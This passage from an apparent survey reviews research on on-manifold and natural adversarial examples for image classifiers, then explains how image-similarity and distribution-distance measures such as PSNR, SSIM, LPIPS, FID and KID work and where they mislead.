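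### Are on-manifold errors just ordinary errors?

Handwriting and faces come without a recipe, so the manifold has to be learned. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, used VAE-GANs, which are autoencoders trained alongside a second network that tries to tell their output from real images. They trained a separate one for each class, with a latent code of ten numbers. The attack then looks for a change ζ to the code z that maximises

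L( f(dec(z + ζ)), y ), with no entry of ζ larger than 0.3

where dec is the decoder that turns a code into an image. This is the usual attack objective, except that the attacker changes the code instead of the pixels. For the result to count, the original label must still be the most probable one under the true data distribution.

Stutz and colleagues found misleading images that stay on the natural distribution for handwritten characters, small pictures of clothing and celebrity faces, although these were much harder to obtain than ordinary adversarial examples. The changes make visual sense. One attack removes the tail of a handwritten 8, and another removes the collar of a pullover.

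They also built a synthetic set called FONTS, made of ten letters in 1,000 typefaces, which a program shifts, shears, scales and rotates. After an ordinary pixel attack on one of these images, they could search for the picture nearest to the result that the program could draw. It was almost always the unaltered original, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as with the dimpled manifold measurements, a random perturbation would be almost perpendicular too. The search could vary only a handful of transformation settings in a space of 784 pixels.

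Their main claim is that errors on the manifold are ordinary generalization errors, the kind a model makes on new data because it has learned imperfectly. To test this, they trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the error rate on new images fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, while ordinary pixel attacks succeeded about as often as before. The relation was clear for FONTS and handwriting but looser for clothing. It also held for faces, although most of the on-manifold faces did not look very realistic.

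The correlation is good evidence that the two kinds of error have a common cause. Stutz and colleagues go further and equate on-manifold robustness with generalization, because on-manifold examples have a non-zero probability under the data distribution. But an error rate is an average over random images, while an attack searches for the worst image near a given one. On the concentric spheres, PGD found errors in a network that had made none on random points, and the latent attack raised the squiggle network's error rate from 1.25% to 5.2%. Better generalization leaves fewer errors for an attacker to use, but a low test error does not show that an attack can't find the ones that remain.

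Kindermans and Staats also object that Stutz and colleagues treat the classes as separate manifolds, although a handwritten 7 and a 1 can be indistinguishable. Anything the decoder for 7s produces then counts as a 7, even when it is so ambiguous that a different label should not count as a classifier error.

### High success rates on approximate manifolds

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, concluded that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. One of their two methods resembles that of Stutz and colleagues and runs PGD on the latent code of a generative model that is given the class to generate. The table gives each network's accuracy under this attack and under ordinary PGD. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

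| Images | Training of the network | Accuracy under pixel attack | Accuracy under latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 38.88% | 7.23% |

Against ordinary networks, the latent attack is stronger than the pixel attack only on CIFAR-10, and by just two percentage points. The large differences are all in networks trained specifically against pixel attacks, which had not been trained on latent ones. Likewise, a CIFAR-10 network trained on latent attacks was only 3.21% accurate under ordinary PGD, a pixel attack. On MNIST, training on both kinds at once gave about 96% accuracy against each.

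The other method does not use generative models. For each class, Xiao and colleagues computed the directions in pixel space along which the training pictures vary most, and allowed only perturbations built from those directions. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, an attack restricted to the top 500 of the 3,072 directions reduced accuracy to 12%. An attack restricted to the bottom 500, along which the pictures hardly vary, reduced it to 22%, and an attack using all directions reduced it to about 5%. On an adversarially trained network, with 1,000 directions in each set, the accuracies were 58.74% and 66.43%, but the paper is inconsistent about which belongs to the top directions and which to the bottom.

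This is the fairer comparison, because both attacks have the same number of directions and the same kind of pixel budget. It shows that directions in which photographs naturally vary are at least as useful to an attacker as other directions. It is little evidence that the resulting images are natural photographs, because a flat space of 500 dimensions contains far more than pictures of one CIFAR-10 class, which Salvatore and colleagues estimated to have about 10 to 20 dimensions.

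Xiao and colleagues also suggest why adversarial training misses on-manifold attacks. In the bell-shaped-cloud model of Ilyas and colleagues, the most damaging changes within a pixel budget are along the directions in which the data vary least, so a network trained on them learns mainly about those directions. Attacks on a latent code mostly follow directions in which the data vary a lot. Xiao and colleagues found the same difference between the two kinds of attack on trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

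### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the attack budgets. A step of a given size in a latent code can change the pixels by different amounts. Xiao and colleagues set the latent budget for each dataset by how good the resulting images looked, choosing 1 for MNIST, 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for ImageNet. They acknowledge that these images can be far from the originals, whereas the pixel attack on CIFAR-10 had to stay within 8/255. A higher success rate for the latent attack is therefore weak evidence about which kind of error is more common near a given photograph, because that attack can redraw the picture while the pixel attack can only add faint speckle.

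The quality of the manifold matters too. The squiggle program is exact, but a learned generator can produce images that no camera would. When Xiao and colleagues trained on their latent attacks, accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 91.80% to 78.93%. This suggests that their generator produced some such images, since training on realistic, correctly labelled pictures would hardly be expected to lower accuracy by 13 points. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 74.72% to 78.10% with the same kind of training, so the generated images there may have been better. Stutz and colleagues found that on-manifold training clearly helped when they had the exact program for generating the images, and that the benefit shrank as the manifold became harder to approximate.

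Only the squiggle experiment recomputes each image's label. The other two assume that a generator conditioned to draw a 7, for example, will still draw a 7 after an attacker changes its latent code. The squiggle result is the most trustworthy of the three on how many errors lie on the distribution itself, but it comes from the least photographic images.

### Checking the labels of images made from scratch

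Human judges can test how well a generator keeps to its label. Song and colleagues used them to check images made with no original at all. Their generator g takes a latent code z and a class y_source and returns an image. It is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, trained in competition with a second network that tries to spot its fakes. The attacker searches for a z that makes this sum small:

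L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

The λs are weights, and the terms are:

- **L₀ = −log f(y_target | g(z, y_source)).** This falls as the attacked classifier f becomes more confident in the wrong label, y_target.
- **L₁ = (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0).** Here z⁰ is a random starting code with m entries. The term is zero until some entry strays more than ε from its starting value. Without it, every search might end at the same image.
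- **L₂ = −log c(y_source | g(z, y_source)).** This grows when c, an auxiliary classifier trained with the generator, stops recognising the intended class.

L₂ serves as a proxy for human judgment during the search, in the hope that c and f make different mistakes. No term measures realism, so realism depends entirely on the generator.

Workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk then labelled the images. Five workers judged each image, with the option to answer that it showed nothing legitimate, and the majority answer became its label. On real MNIST digits, 99.6% of the majority labels were correct.

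The first targets were two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, which are mathematically proven to limit the share of images whose label small perturbations can change. For perturbations of up to 0.1, the proven limits were 35.0% and 5.8%. Song and colleagues made 1,000 images per digit that fooled each classifier, and people confirmed the intended label for 86.6% and 88.8% of them. The proofs still hold because they cover only perturbations of existing images. Against adversarially trained classifiers, people confirmed the intended label for 85.2% of images for MNIST, 84.2% for photographed house numbers and 91.1% for the sex of celebrity faces. Every image already fooled the classifier, so these percentages measure how often people accepted the intended label and are not ordinary attack success rates.

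When the generator was supposed to draw a 1, people confirmed the label less often than average, only 48.3% of the time for attacks on one certified classifier and 57.3% for attacks on the other. Telling a generator which class to draw therefore doesn't guarantee that it will draw that class when someone is searching for classifier errors, even with a term like L₂ to discourage drift. This is a reason to distrust success rates from generated images that nobody has checked.

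A recognisable image can still look synthetic. Song and colleagues showed people a generated digit next to a real one and asked which was synthetic. People chose correctly 76.8% of the time for digits generated to attack the first certified classifier and 78.2% for the second, compared with the 50% expected if the images were indistinguishable. PGD images with similar attack success rates were easier to spot, at 92.9% and 87.6%, but the attacks required perturbation budgets of 0.31 and 0.2, which leave obvious marks on a digit.

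Most of these images exploit something particular to the network under attack, although they come from a model of the data distribution. Song and colleagues took the images made against an adversarially trained MNIST classifier, kept those that people accepted, and tested them on other networks. Three networks without certified defences labelled 92.7% to 95.1% of them correctly, compared with more than 99% of ordinary digits. The two certified classifiers did worse, at 77.1% and 84.3%.

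### Text-to-image models

Diffusion models have since replaced GANs in this work. They start from random noise and remove it step by step, and models such as Stable Diffusion let a written prompt guide the process. *SD-NAE* describes an attack that keeps the noise fixed and changes the numbers that represent one word of the prompt. For the prompt "A high-quality image of cat", the attacker adjusts the numbers for "cat" until a classifier no longer labels the generated image as a cat.

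The test used 20 starting images for each of ten categories, including broccoli, gorilla and microphone. A ResNet-50 classified all the starting images correctly. In 43.5% of the 200 runs, the search produced an image that still showed the right category but that the classifier got wrong. Changing the noise instead worked in 10% of runs, and changing the representation of the whole prompt worked in 20%. The researchers served as the human judges, and they report that some images were absurd and far from natural.

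The team started with 100 random ImageNet categories and kept only the 25 where the ResNet-50 was at least 90% accurate on unattacked images from the generator. In the other 75, the classifier got more than 10% of the generated images wrong before any attack, either because the images differed from its training photographs or because they did not show what the prompt asked for.

Sato, Yue and colleagues, in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, studied the opposite error, where a model detects an object that people do not see. Their Natural Denoising Diffusion attack needs no search and no access to the target model. The attacker prompts an image model for, say, a blue, square stop sign with "hello" on it and a checkerboard pattern. Object detectors, networks that locate and label things in a picture, often still label the result a stop sign.

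The best-known result is that detectors found a stop sign in 88% of images from the generator DeepFloyd IF in which only the word had changed, while 93% of people said there was none. This result is weaker than it looks, partly because the 82 participants recognised real stop signs only 65% of the time. People may also answer "no" to a red octagon that reads "hello" because it isn't an instruction to stop, yet it is reasonable for a detector to respond to the octagon. The two percentages also cover different sets of images, since people saw only three images per prompt, chosen from those that had fooled at least one detector.

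Prompts that remove every defining feature make a better test. These are the results for DeepFloyd IF, with the detector figures averaged over five detectors:

| Object | Detectors that find it | People who see it | People who see it in real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 32% | 8% | 65% |
| Fire hydrant | 47% | 2% | 88% |
| Horse | 26% | 7% | 82% |

Here the gap is harder to explain away, though it depends on the generator. With DALL-E 2, the detectors found only 6% of the stop signs and 4% of the fire hydrants. Sato and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described. A classifier trained on pictures meant to lack non-robust features recognised 61% of the stop signs generated without their usual features, compared with 78% for an ordinary classifier, although both scored 93% on normal generated stop signs. Sato and colleagues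 also printed 11 of their images and showed them to a parked Tesla Model 3, which displayed a stop sign for eight. But these pictures are not strictly close to the natural distribution. The prompts deliberately ask for objects that hardly exist, and a model of natural images can generate images that would be improbable as photographs.

*NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) questions whether a generator keeps an attack on the manifold. It examined an earlier method that uses the attacked classifier's gradient to nudge the image towards a wrong label at each denoising step. Images made with and without the nudges were almost identical. The attack had added a faint perturbation to a generated picture, much as PGD adds one to a photograph.

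The new method computes the gradient over several transformed copies of the image, since cropping and rotation tend to weaken faint perturbations. It also steers the generator towards a prompt that names both classes, such as "banana and burger". In versions that aim for a similar wrong class, both the earlier method and the new one fooled the attacked ResNet-50 more than 99% of the time. Against eight other networks, the earlier method succeeded about 39% of the time on average, and the new one about 64%.

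An attack in this comparison counts as successful when the predicted label differs from the class the image was supposed to show, even if the label is reasonable, as "banana" may be for a picture that blends a burger with a banana. Some of the errors would probably have occurred without an attack, since a classifier often misread ordinary generated images in the preparation for *SD-NAE*. Collins and colleagues say that visible artefacts inflated the success rate in one of their settings, in which they attacked a large vision transformer and targeted random wrong classes.

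### Unaltered photographs

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built the test set ImageNet-A from real photographs, so the realism of its images is not in doubt. They searched a huge pool of natural images and kept those that a chosen classifier got wrong, which they called natural adversarial examples. Collins and colleagues describe learned associations as a typical cause of such errors. For example, a model that has learned to associate sharks with the sea may fail on a shark lying on sand. Different classifiers often fail on the same photographs, presumably because they have learned the same shortcuts. Defences that try to remove a perturbation don't help because these photographs have not been perturbed.

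ImageNet-A proves that errors exist among real photographs, but it can't show how common they are, because the filter discards everything the classifier got right. The set also depends on which classifier was used for filtering. Some photographs are hard for any model, but others are included because of a quirk of that classifier, and a different model will get many of those right without being better overall. Filtering is also limited to images already in the pool, so an attacker who needs a particular object mistaken for another particular object may search a very large collection and find nothing. This was a main reason for developing *SD-NAE*.

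Selecting only photographs that a classifier got wrong, as ImageNet-A does, also means that the set as a whole may not resemble ordinary photographs, even though each image is real. Collins and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet inception distance, a score for how far apart two sets of images are. Their unaltered baseline photographs scored 58.0 against ImageNet's validation images and 94.7 against ImageNet-A. Differences in the mix of categories may account for part of the gap.

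They used the same score to argue that their generated images resemble natural errors, but the support is uneven. For attacks on the ResNet-50, the version targeting random classes scored 77.3 against ImageNet-A, closer than the earlier method at 92.4. The version targeting similar classes produced better-looking images but scored 95.9, slightly further away than the unaltered photographs. Oddly, images from the earlier attack also scored closer to ImageNet's validation set, at about 49 to 50, than the real photographs did, at 58.0. A small advantage in FID is therefore poor evidence that an attack has stayed on the natural distribution.

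Current models classify most of ImageNet-A correctly. *IronViT* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) reports that PE-Core-L/14, the best model of its size, labelled 90.24% of the photographs correctly, followed by SigLIP2 with 85.56%. Three others scored between about 80% and 82%. All of them matched images to written category names, without training on the task itself. The errors on most of these photographs therefore came from particular models and their training, not from anything that makes the images unclassifiable. The scores don't show that newer models make few errors of their own on real photographs, because finding those errors would take a new search with one of the newer models as the filter.

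## How closeness is computed for single images and for sets

Generated attack images have scored closer to ImageNet's validation photographs on the Fréchet inception distance (FID) than some real photographs have. Interpreting this odd result requires knowing what FID computes. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the common measures into three families: full-reference measures compare an altered image with its original, no-reference measures score one image alone, and distributional measures compare two sets of images. These families roughly match imperceptibility, realism and distribution-closeness, respectively.

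### Pixel differences

The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, is the L2 norm in other units. It starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes over all colour values:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher score means a closer match. If an attack changes every colour value by 16 on the 0–255 scale, the MSE is 16² = 256 and the PSNR is 10 · log₁₀(65,025/256), or about 24 dB. Halving every change adds about 6 dB.

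Very different alterations of a 224 by 224 picture have this same score:

- brightening every value by 16 levels, which looks like a slightly longer exposure
- raising or lowering each value by 16 levels at random, which covers the picture in speckle
- changing every value by 128 levels inside one square of 28 by 28 pixels and leaving the rest alone

The square covers 1/64 of the picture, so the mean squared change is 128²/64, which is again 256. An L-infinity budget of 16/255 would exclude the square but permit both the brightening and the speckle. Neither norm depends on how the changes are arranged or what the picture shows beneath them.

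### Structure and colour

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, illustrated the problem with five altered versions of a photograph of a boat. All had an MSE of 210, or about 24.9 dB, but they differed drastically in quality. Their alternative, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two images. For a window x in the original and the same window y in the altered image, it is

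SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

where μ is the mean brightness, σ² the variance and σₓᵧ the covariance of the two windows. The constants, about 6.5 and 58.5, prevent division by numbers close to zero. Identical windows score 1, and the score for the whole image is the average over all windows.

The table applies the formula to three windows with a mean brightness of 100. Both alterations have a PSNR of 24 dB.

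| Window | Standard deviation of brightness | SSIM after brightening by 16 | SSIM after random speckle of ±16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, like sky | 5 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Moderately detailed | 20 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Strongly textured, like gravel | 50 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Speckle lowers the score much more in a smooth window than in a textured one, just as noise is easier to see in a clear sky than in gravel. The same brightening would also lower the score more in a dark window, to 0.85 if the mean were 20 instead of 100.

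For the boat, the SSIM was 0.99 after brightening, 0.92 after contrast stretching, 0.77 with scattered black and white dots, 0.71 after blurring and 0.69 after heavy JPEG compression. Wang and colleagues also searched for the highest and lowest SSIM possible at a fixed, large MSE of 2,500. Starting from a noisy picture with an SSIM of 0.30, they reached a high of 0.93 and a low of −0.54. The SSIM can therefore vary widely among images with the same PSNR.

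SSIM was meant to measure quality, so a high score does not mean that a change is imperceptible. The contrast-stretched boat image keeps nearly all the structure of the original and scores 0.92, but Wang and colleagues point out that people can easily see the difference. SSIM also compares windows at the same position, so a small shift or rotation can lower the score sharply. In its original form, SSIM uses only brightness, so a change of hue at constant brightness would not lower the score.

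The colour difference ΔE covers that case. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, use its latest version, CIEDE2000. Leaving out constants that are normally 1, the formula for one pixel is

ΔE = √[(ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R]

L is lightness, C is chroma (how vivid the colour is) and H is hue. The S terms account for people noticing differences more easily in some colours than in others, and R corrects for an interaction between chroma and hue. If the weighted differences are 3 in lightness and 4 in chroma, and hue does not change, ΔE is 5.

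Zhao and colleagues average ΔE over all pixels. Like PSNR, this average can be the same for scattered specks and a smooth tint. It is most useful for attacks that change colours, where a large change in pixel values may look small.

### Distances between network features

The learned perceptual image patch similarity, or LPIPS, compares what happens inside a neural network when it processes the two images. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, compute it in four steps:

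1. Run both images through a network trained for another task, such as classification, and record the activations at several layers. Each position in a layer has a list of numbers, one per channel.
2. Rescale every list to length 1.
3. At each position, subtract one list from the other, multiply each channel's difference by a weight w, square the results and add them up.
4. Average over the positions in each layer, then add up the layers.

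As a formula, with ŷ for the rescaled lists, this is

d(x, x₀) = Σ over layers l of (1/HₗWₗ) · Σ over positions of ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷ − ŷ₀)‖²

where Hₗ and Wₗ are the layer's height and width and ⊙ means multiplying channel by channel. Suppose a position has two channels with activations (3, 4) in the original and (4, 3) in the altered image. Rescaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). With both weights at 1, the position contributes 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If the altered image had given (6, 8) instead, the contribution would be zero, because rescaling removes overall strength.

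To set the LPIPS weights, Zhang and colleagues showed people a 64-by-64-pixel patch with two distorted versions and asked which version was closer to the original. They then fitted the weights (1,472 for the VGG network) to the answers, leaving the network unchanged. LPIPS matches such choices better than PSNR or SSIM does. But because people only chose the closer of two patches, no particular LPIPS value marks the point at which a change becomes visible.

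The distortions included noise, blur, shifts, compression and the output of image-processing networks, but no adversarial perturbations. An adversarial perturbation is chosen for its effect on a network's activations. If the network inside LPIPS also responds to it, the score may rise more than the visible change warrants. Scores also depend on which network LPIPS uses. Zhao and colleagues use AlexNet and *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) uses VGG, so their values are not interchangeable.

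A further weakness is that LPIPS compares activations position by position. Two photographs of the same lawn look alike, but their blades of grass don't line up, so LPIPS can be high. DISTS, from another paper titled *Image Quality Assessment* (2020), allows for this. It treats each feature map, meaning one channel's activations over the whole image, much as SSIM treats a window:

- The texture term compares the two means: (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)/(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁).
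- The structure term compares the patterns: (2σₓᵧ + c₂)/(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂).

DISTS is 1 minus a weighted sum of all these terms, with weights that add up to 1. If an attack replaces one patch of grass with another, the means hardly change and the texture terms stay near 1, although the structure terms fall. This tolerance makes DISTS better suited to measuring realism than imperceptibility, since a person comparing the two pictures might spot the replacement. Because the means are taken over the whole image, a conspicuous flaw in one corner changes them only slightly.

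TOPIQ gives more weight to distortions in regions that matter to the content. Its network first extracts high-level features, which represent what the picture shows, and uses them to focus the assessment of local distortions on important regions (*Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression*, 2025). Damage to a face can therefore count for more than equal damage to a blank wall. Dai and colleagues use the full-reference version. An odd TOPIQ score is harder to explain than a low PSNR, because TOPIQ has no short formula and which regions count as important is learned.

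### Scoring an image without its original

No-reference scores rely on regularities that nearly all photographs share. *MIEScore* (2026) describes this principle for two older measures, DIIVINE and BRISQUE: natural images have strong statistical regularities, and distortions disturb them. The natural image quality evaluator, or NIQE, applies the principle in three steps:

1. Subtract the local mean from each pixel's brightness and divide by the local standard deviation. In clean photographs, the results follow a characteristic curve with a single central peak.
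2. Cut the image into patches and describe each patch by 36 numbers, which record the shape of that curve and how neighbouring pixels vary together.
3. Fit a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the patches. Compare it with a Gaussian fitted in advance to sharp patches from natural photographs.

With means ν and covariance matrices Σ, the score is

NIQE = √[(ν₁ − ν₂)ᵀ · ((Σ₁ + Σ₂)/2)⁻¹ · (ν₁ − ν₂)]

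For a single feature with means of 2 and 3 and variances of 0.2 and 0.3, the score is 1/√0.25 = 2, where 0.25 is the average of the two variances. A lower score means more natural statistics. Dividing by the variance gives a deviation more weight when the feature varies little across photographs.

NIQE works well for speckle, which disturbs the local statistics it measures. However, it contains no information about objects, so a good score is evidence that the image surface looks clean but very little evidence that the scene is plausible. A stop sign with scrambled letters or a dog with five legs can have ordinary local statistics. Conversely, a real photograph of fog or a starry sky may have unusual ones.

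### The Fréchet distance between two sets

To compare sets, researchers usually convert each image into a list of features and then compare the two clouds of points. The Fréchet distance replaces each cloud with a Gaussian that has the same mean μ and covariance Σ:

d² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². For means of 0 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, the squared distance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

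FID is this squared distance computed on 2,048 features from Inception-V3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. A lower FID means the two sets are closer. FID combines the quality of the images with their variety because the formula includes both means and spreads, as *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset* (2024) notes. For example, a generator that makes flawless pictures of a single dog would score badly because its images lack variety.

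What a score means depends on the reference set. Zhao and colleagues compare adversarial images with the original images, so an attack that changed nothing would score exactly zero. Images made from scratch have no originals, so researchers compare them with a separate collection. Even untouched photographs can then score well above zero, and the baseline photographs of Collins and colleagues scored 58.0, so scores from the two kinds of comparison should not be ranked together.

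A low Fréchet distance also doesn't guarantee that each image is natural. Suppose one feature has the values −1, −1, 1 and 1 in four photographs, and −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41 in four adversarial images. Both sets have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the distance between them is zero, although none of the adversarial images has a value that appears in the photographs.

A few bad images in a mostly good set can also have little effect on the score. If an attack moves every image by five standard deviations along one feature, the squared distance is 25. If it moves only one image in a hundred that far, the mean shifts by 0.05, the standard deviation grows from 1 to about 1.12, and the squared distance is about 0.016. The score falls by a factor of about 1,500 when the number of bad images falls by a factor of only 100.

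FID also depends on whether an attack shifts all images in the same direction. Moving every image by +0.5 along a feature with a standard deviation of 1 adds 0.25 to FID. Moving a random half by +0.5 and the other half by −0.5 leaves the mean unchanged and adds only about 0.014. A viewer could not tell from a single image which kind of attack had produced it. Zhao and colleagues similarly explain why attacks that apply much the same perturbation to every image have especially high FID.

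Resizing adds more uncertainty, because researchers have to fit their images to the one size Inception accepts. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) reports that common resizing functions introduce artefacts, and that small differences in resizing can lead to vastly different scores. For adversarial images, resizing can also smooth away part of a fine perturbation before Inception processes it.

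Some researchers keep the Fréchet formula but replace Inception with DINOv2, a network that Meta trained on unlabelled pictures. Inception was trained to separate ImageNet's thousand categories, so its features emphasise what distinguishes them. DINOv2 features cover more of a picture's content. They may also respond less to perturbations aimed at ImageNet classifiers, in which case the score would reflect visible differences more accurately but be less sensitive to faint statistical traces. The two versions produce scores on different scales, and the objections about averages apply to both.

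### Why small samples raise FID

Two random halves of the same photo collection have a true distance of zero, but their measured FID is positive. The simplest cause is the error in an estimated mean. If the features have covariance Σ, the mean of N images misses the true mean by an average squared distance of

Tr(Σ)/N

The Fréchet formula squares the difference between the means, so errors in the estimated means add up instead of cancelling when they go in opposite directions. With 2,048 independent features of variance 1, these errors increase the computed distance by about 2.05 for 1,000 images and 0.04 for 50,000.

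Errors in the covariance estimate can inflate the distance more. A thousand images can vary in at most 999 directions, so the estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 1,049 of the 2,048 directions. When the estimate is compared with the true covariance in this example, each of those directions adds 1 to the squared distance. Real Inception features vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so the actual inflation is much smaller, but it has the same cause.

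Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, derived the general form of the error. FID is a curved function of estimated quantities. An estimate with random error ξ, whose average is zero and whose variance is C/N, changes a smooth function G by about ξG′ + ξ²G″/2. The ξG′ part averages out and the squared part doesn't, which leaves

average FID from N images ≈ true FID + K/N

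K depends on the generator as well as on the features, so using the same N for every generator does not make a comparison fair. Suppose generator A has a true FID of 10 and a K of 20,000, and generator B has a true FID of 10.5 and a K of 10,000. With 10,000 images, A scores 12 and B scores 11.5, so B appears better. With 50,000 images, A scores 10.4 and B scores 10.7.

Chong and Forsyth saw such a reversal between two networks of the same design that they had trained separately. When they plotted FID against 1/N for several generators, they got nearly straight lines with very different slopes. Repeating a measurement does not reveal the bias, because every run has the same bias. Over 50 runs with 50,000 images each, scores typically varied by only about 0.05.

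To correct for this, they compute FID at 15 sample sizes between 5,000 and 50,000, fit a straight line to the scores against 1/N, and extend it to 1/N = 0, which corresponds to unlimited images. When they used 50,000 images to predict the score for 100,000, the predictions were accurate.

Attack studies often use far fewer images. Dai and colleagues test on 1,000, a fifth of the smallest sample in those fits. The bias is probably milder when the adversarial images are altered copies of the reference images, because the same sampling error affects both sets and largely cancels. It does not cancel for images made from scratch. For altered copies, the bias left in the mean term of FID is the variance of the shifts in image features caused by the attack, divided by N. These shifts vary more under some attacks than others, so small differences in FID between attacks are still unreliable.

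### Other ways to compare sets

The kernel distance, or maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), does not fit Gaussians. It uses a kernel k, a function that gives the similarity of two items, and compares similarity within the sets with similarity between them:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent draws from one distribution, and y and y′ from the other. For the two bell curves from the Fréchet example, we can use the kernel exp(−(a − b)²/2), which is 1 when a and b are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The average similarity is 0.577 within the first distribution, 0.426 within the second and 0.471 between them, so MMD² is about 0.06. With the simpler kernel k(a, b) = ab, MMD² would be 0.25, the squared difference of the means, and the difference in spread would have no effect.

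The kernel inception distance (KID) is MMD on Inception features with a polynomial kernel. It leaves out each image's similarity to itself, which removes the sample-size bias. KID is therefore correct on average even for small sets, although single measurements vary a lot. Chong and Forsyth suggest that few researchers have adopted KID because of this variance. *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) cites an earlier comparison in which KID outperformed FID.

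The sliced Wasserstein distance compares the full shape of two clouds, one direction at a time:

1. Pick a random direction in feature space and project every point onto it.
2. Sort the projected values in each set and pair them in order, smallest with smallest.
3. Average the squared differences between the pairs.
4. Repeat for many directions and average the results.

The two sets of four values that had a Fréchet distance of zero have paired differences of 0.41, 1, 1 and 0.41, and the squares of these differences average 0.59. The measure therefore detects a difference that does not show up in the means and variances. In thousands of dimensions, however, a difference confined to a few directions contributes little to most random projections.

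Four further scores separate quality from variety. They draw a ball around each image in feature space that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour in the same set, and treat the balls as a rough map of where the set lies:

- **Precision** is the share of generated images inside at least one ball around a real image.
- **Recall** is the share of real images inside at least one ball around a generated image.
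- **Density** counts how many real-image balls each generated image falls in, adds up the counts and divides by k times the number of generated images. It is about 1 when both sets have the same distribution.
- **Coverage** is the share of real-image balls that contain at least one generated image.

Suppose the real images lie at 0, 1, 2 and 12 on a line, the generated ones at 5, 6, 7 and 8, and k is 2. The ball around the outlier at 12 stretches from 1 to 23 and contains every generated image, so precision is 100%. No other real image's ball contains a generated image, so density is 4/(2 × 4) = 0.5 and coverage is 25%. Recall is zero. Density and coverage are less sensitive than precision to such outliers.

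For adversarial images, precision and density are more relevant than measures of diversity, because altered copies of varied photographs are also varied. But a faint perturbation may leave an image well inside the ball around its original in feature space, so a perfect score means only that the features moved little compared with the distances between photographs.

### Likelihood under a generative model

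Distribution-closeness, taken literally, is a matter of probability, and some generative models can calculate one. An autoregressive model, for instance, predicts each colour value from those before it. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the probability of the whole image:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Researchers usually report −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of colour values in the image, where p(x) is the probability a model assigns to the image. The result is in bits per dimension, and a lower figure means a more probable image. Yang Song and colleagues found in *PixelDefend* (2017) that standard attacks made images less probable under such a model, even when people could hardly see the change. This is fairly direct evidence that small-perturbation attacks move images away from the distribution of natural images.

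High likelihood does not imply naturalness for photographs, just as it did not for Theis's biased coin. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues showed that several kinds of model trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 test images, although the training data contained no house numbers.

For example, a model might be a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 3,072 dimensions. Its log-density is a constant minus half the squared distance from the centre. Its own samples have a squared distance of about 3,072. Foreign data with the same centre but half the spread have a squared distance of about 768, so their log-density is higher by about 1,152. Yet the model would practically never generate a point that close to the centre, because the squared distance of its own samples varies by only about 78.

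A typicality test, which rejects scores that are too high as well as too low, would catch the foreign data in this example. It would miss an image that differs from photographs but has an ordinary total likelihood. An attacker could smooth the picture slightly to compensate for the speckle, since smooth images tend to be more probable under these models. The result also depends on how well the model has learned the distribution, which is hard to verify for photographs.

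### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test takes one set of clean images and one set of suspect images and estimates how surprising their difference would be if both came from the same distribution. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, describe the usual procedure, a permutation test:

1. Compute a distance between the two sets, such as MMD.
2. Pool all the images, divide them at random into two new sets of the original sizes and compute the distance again.
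3. Repeat many times.
4. Raise an alarm if the original distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

If all the images are clean, the original division is like any other random division, so the rate of false alarms is at most about 5%. This limit holds for any distance and any number of images, but a test with very few images has little power. With three images in each set, there are only 20 possible divisions, and swapping the two sets doesn't change the distance, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance 10% of the time.

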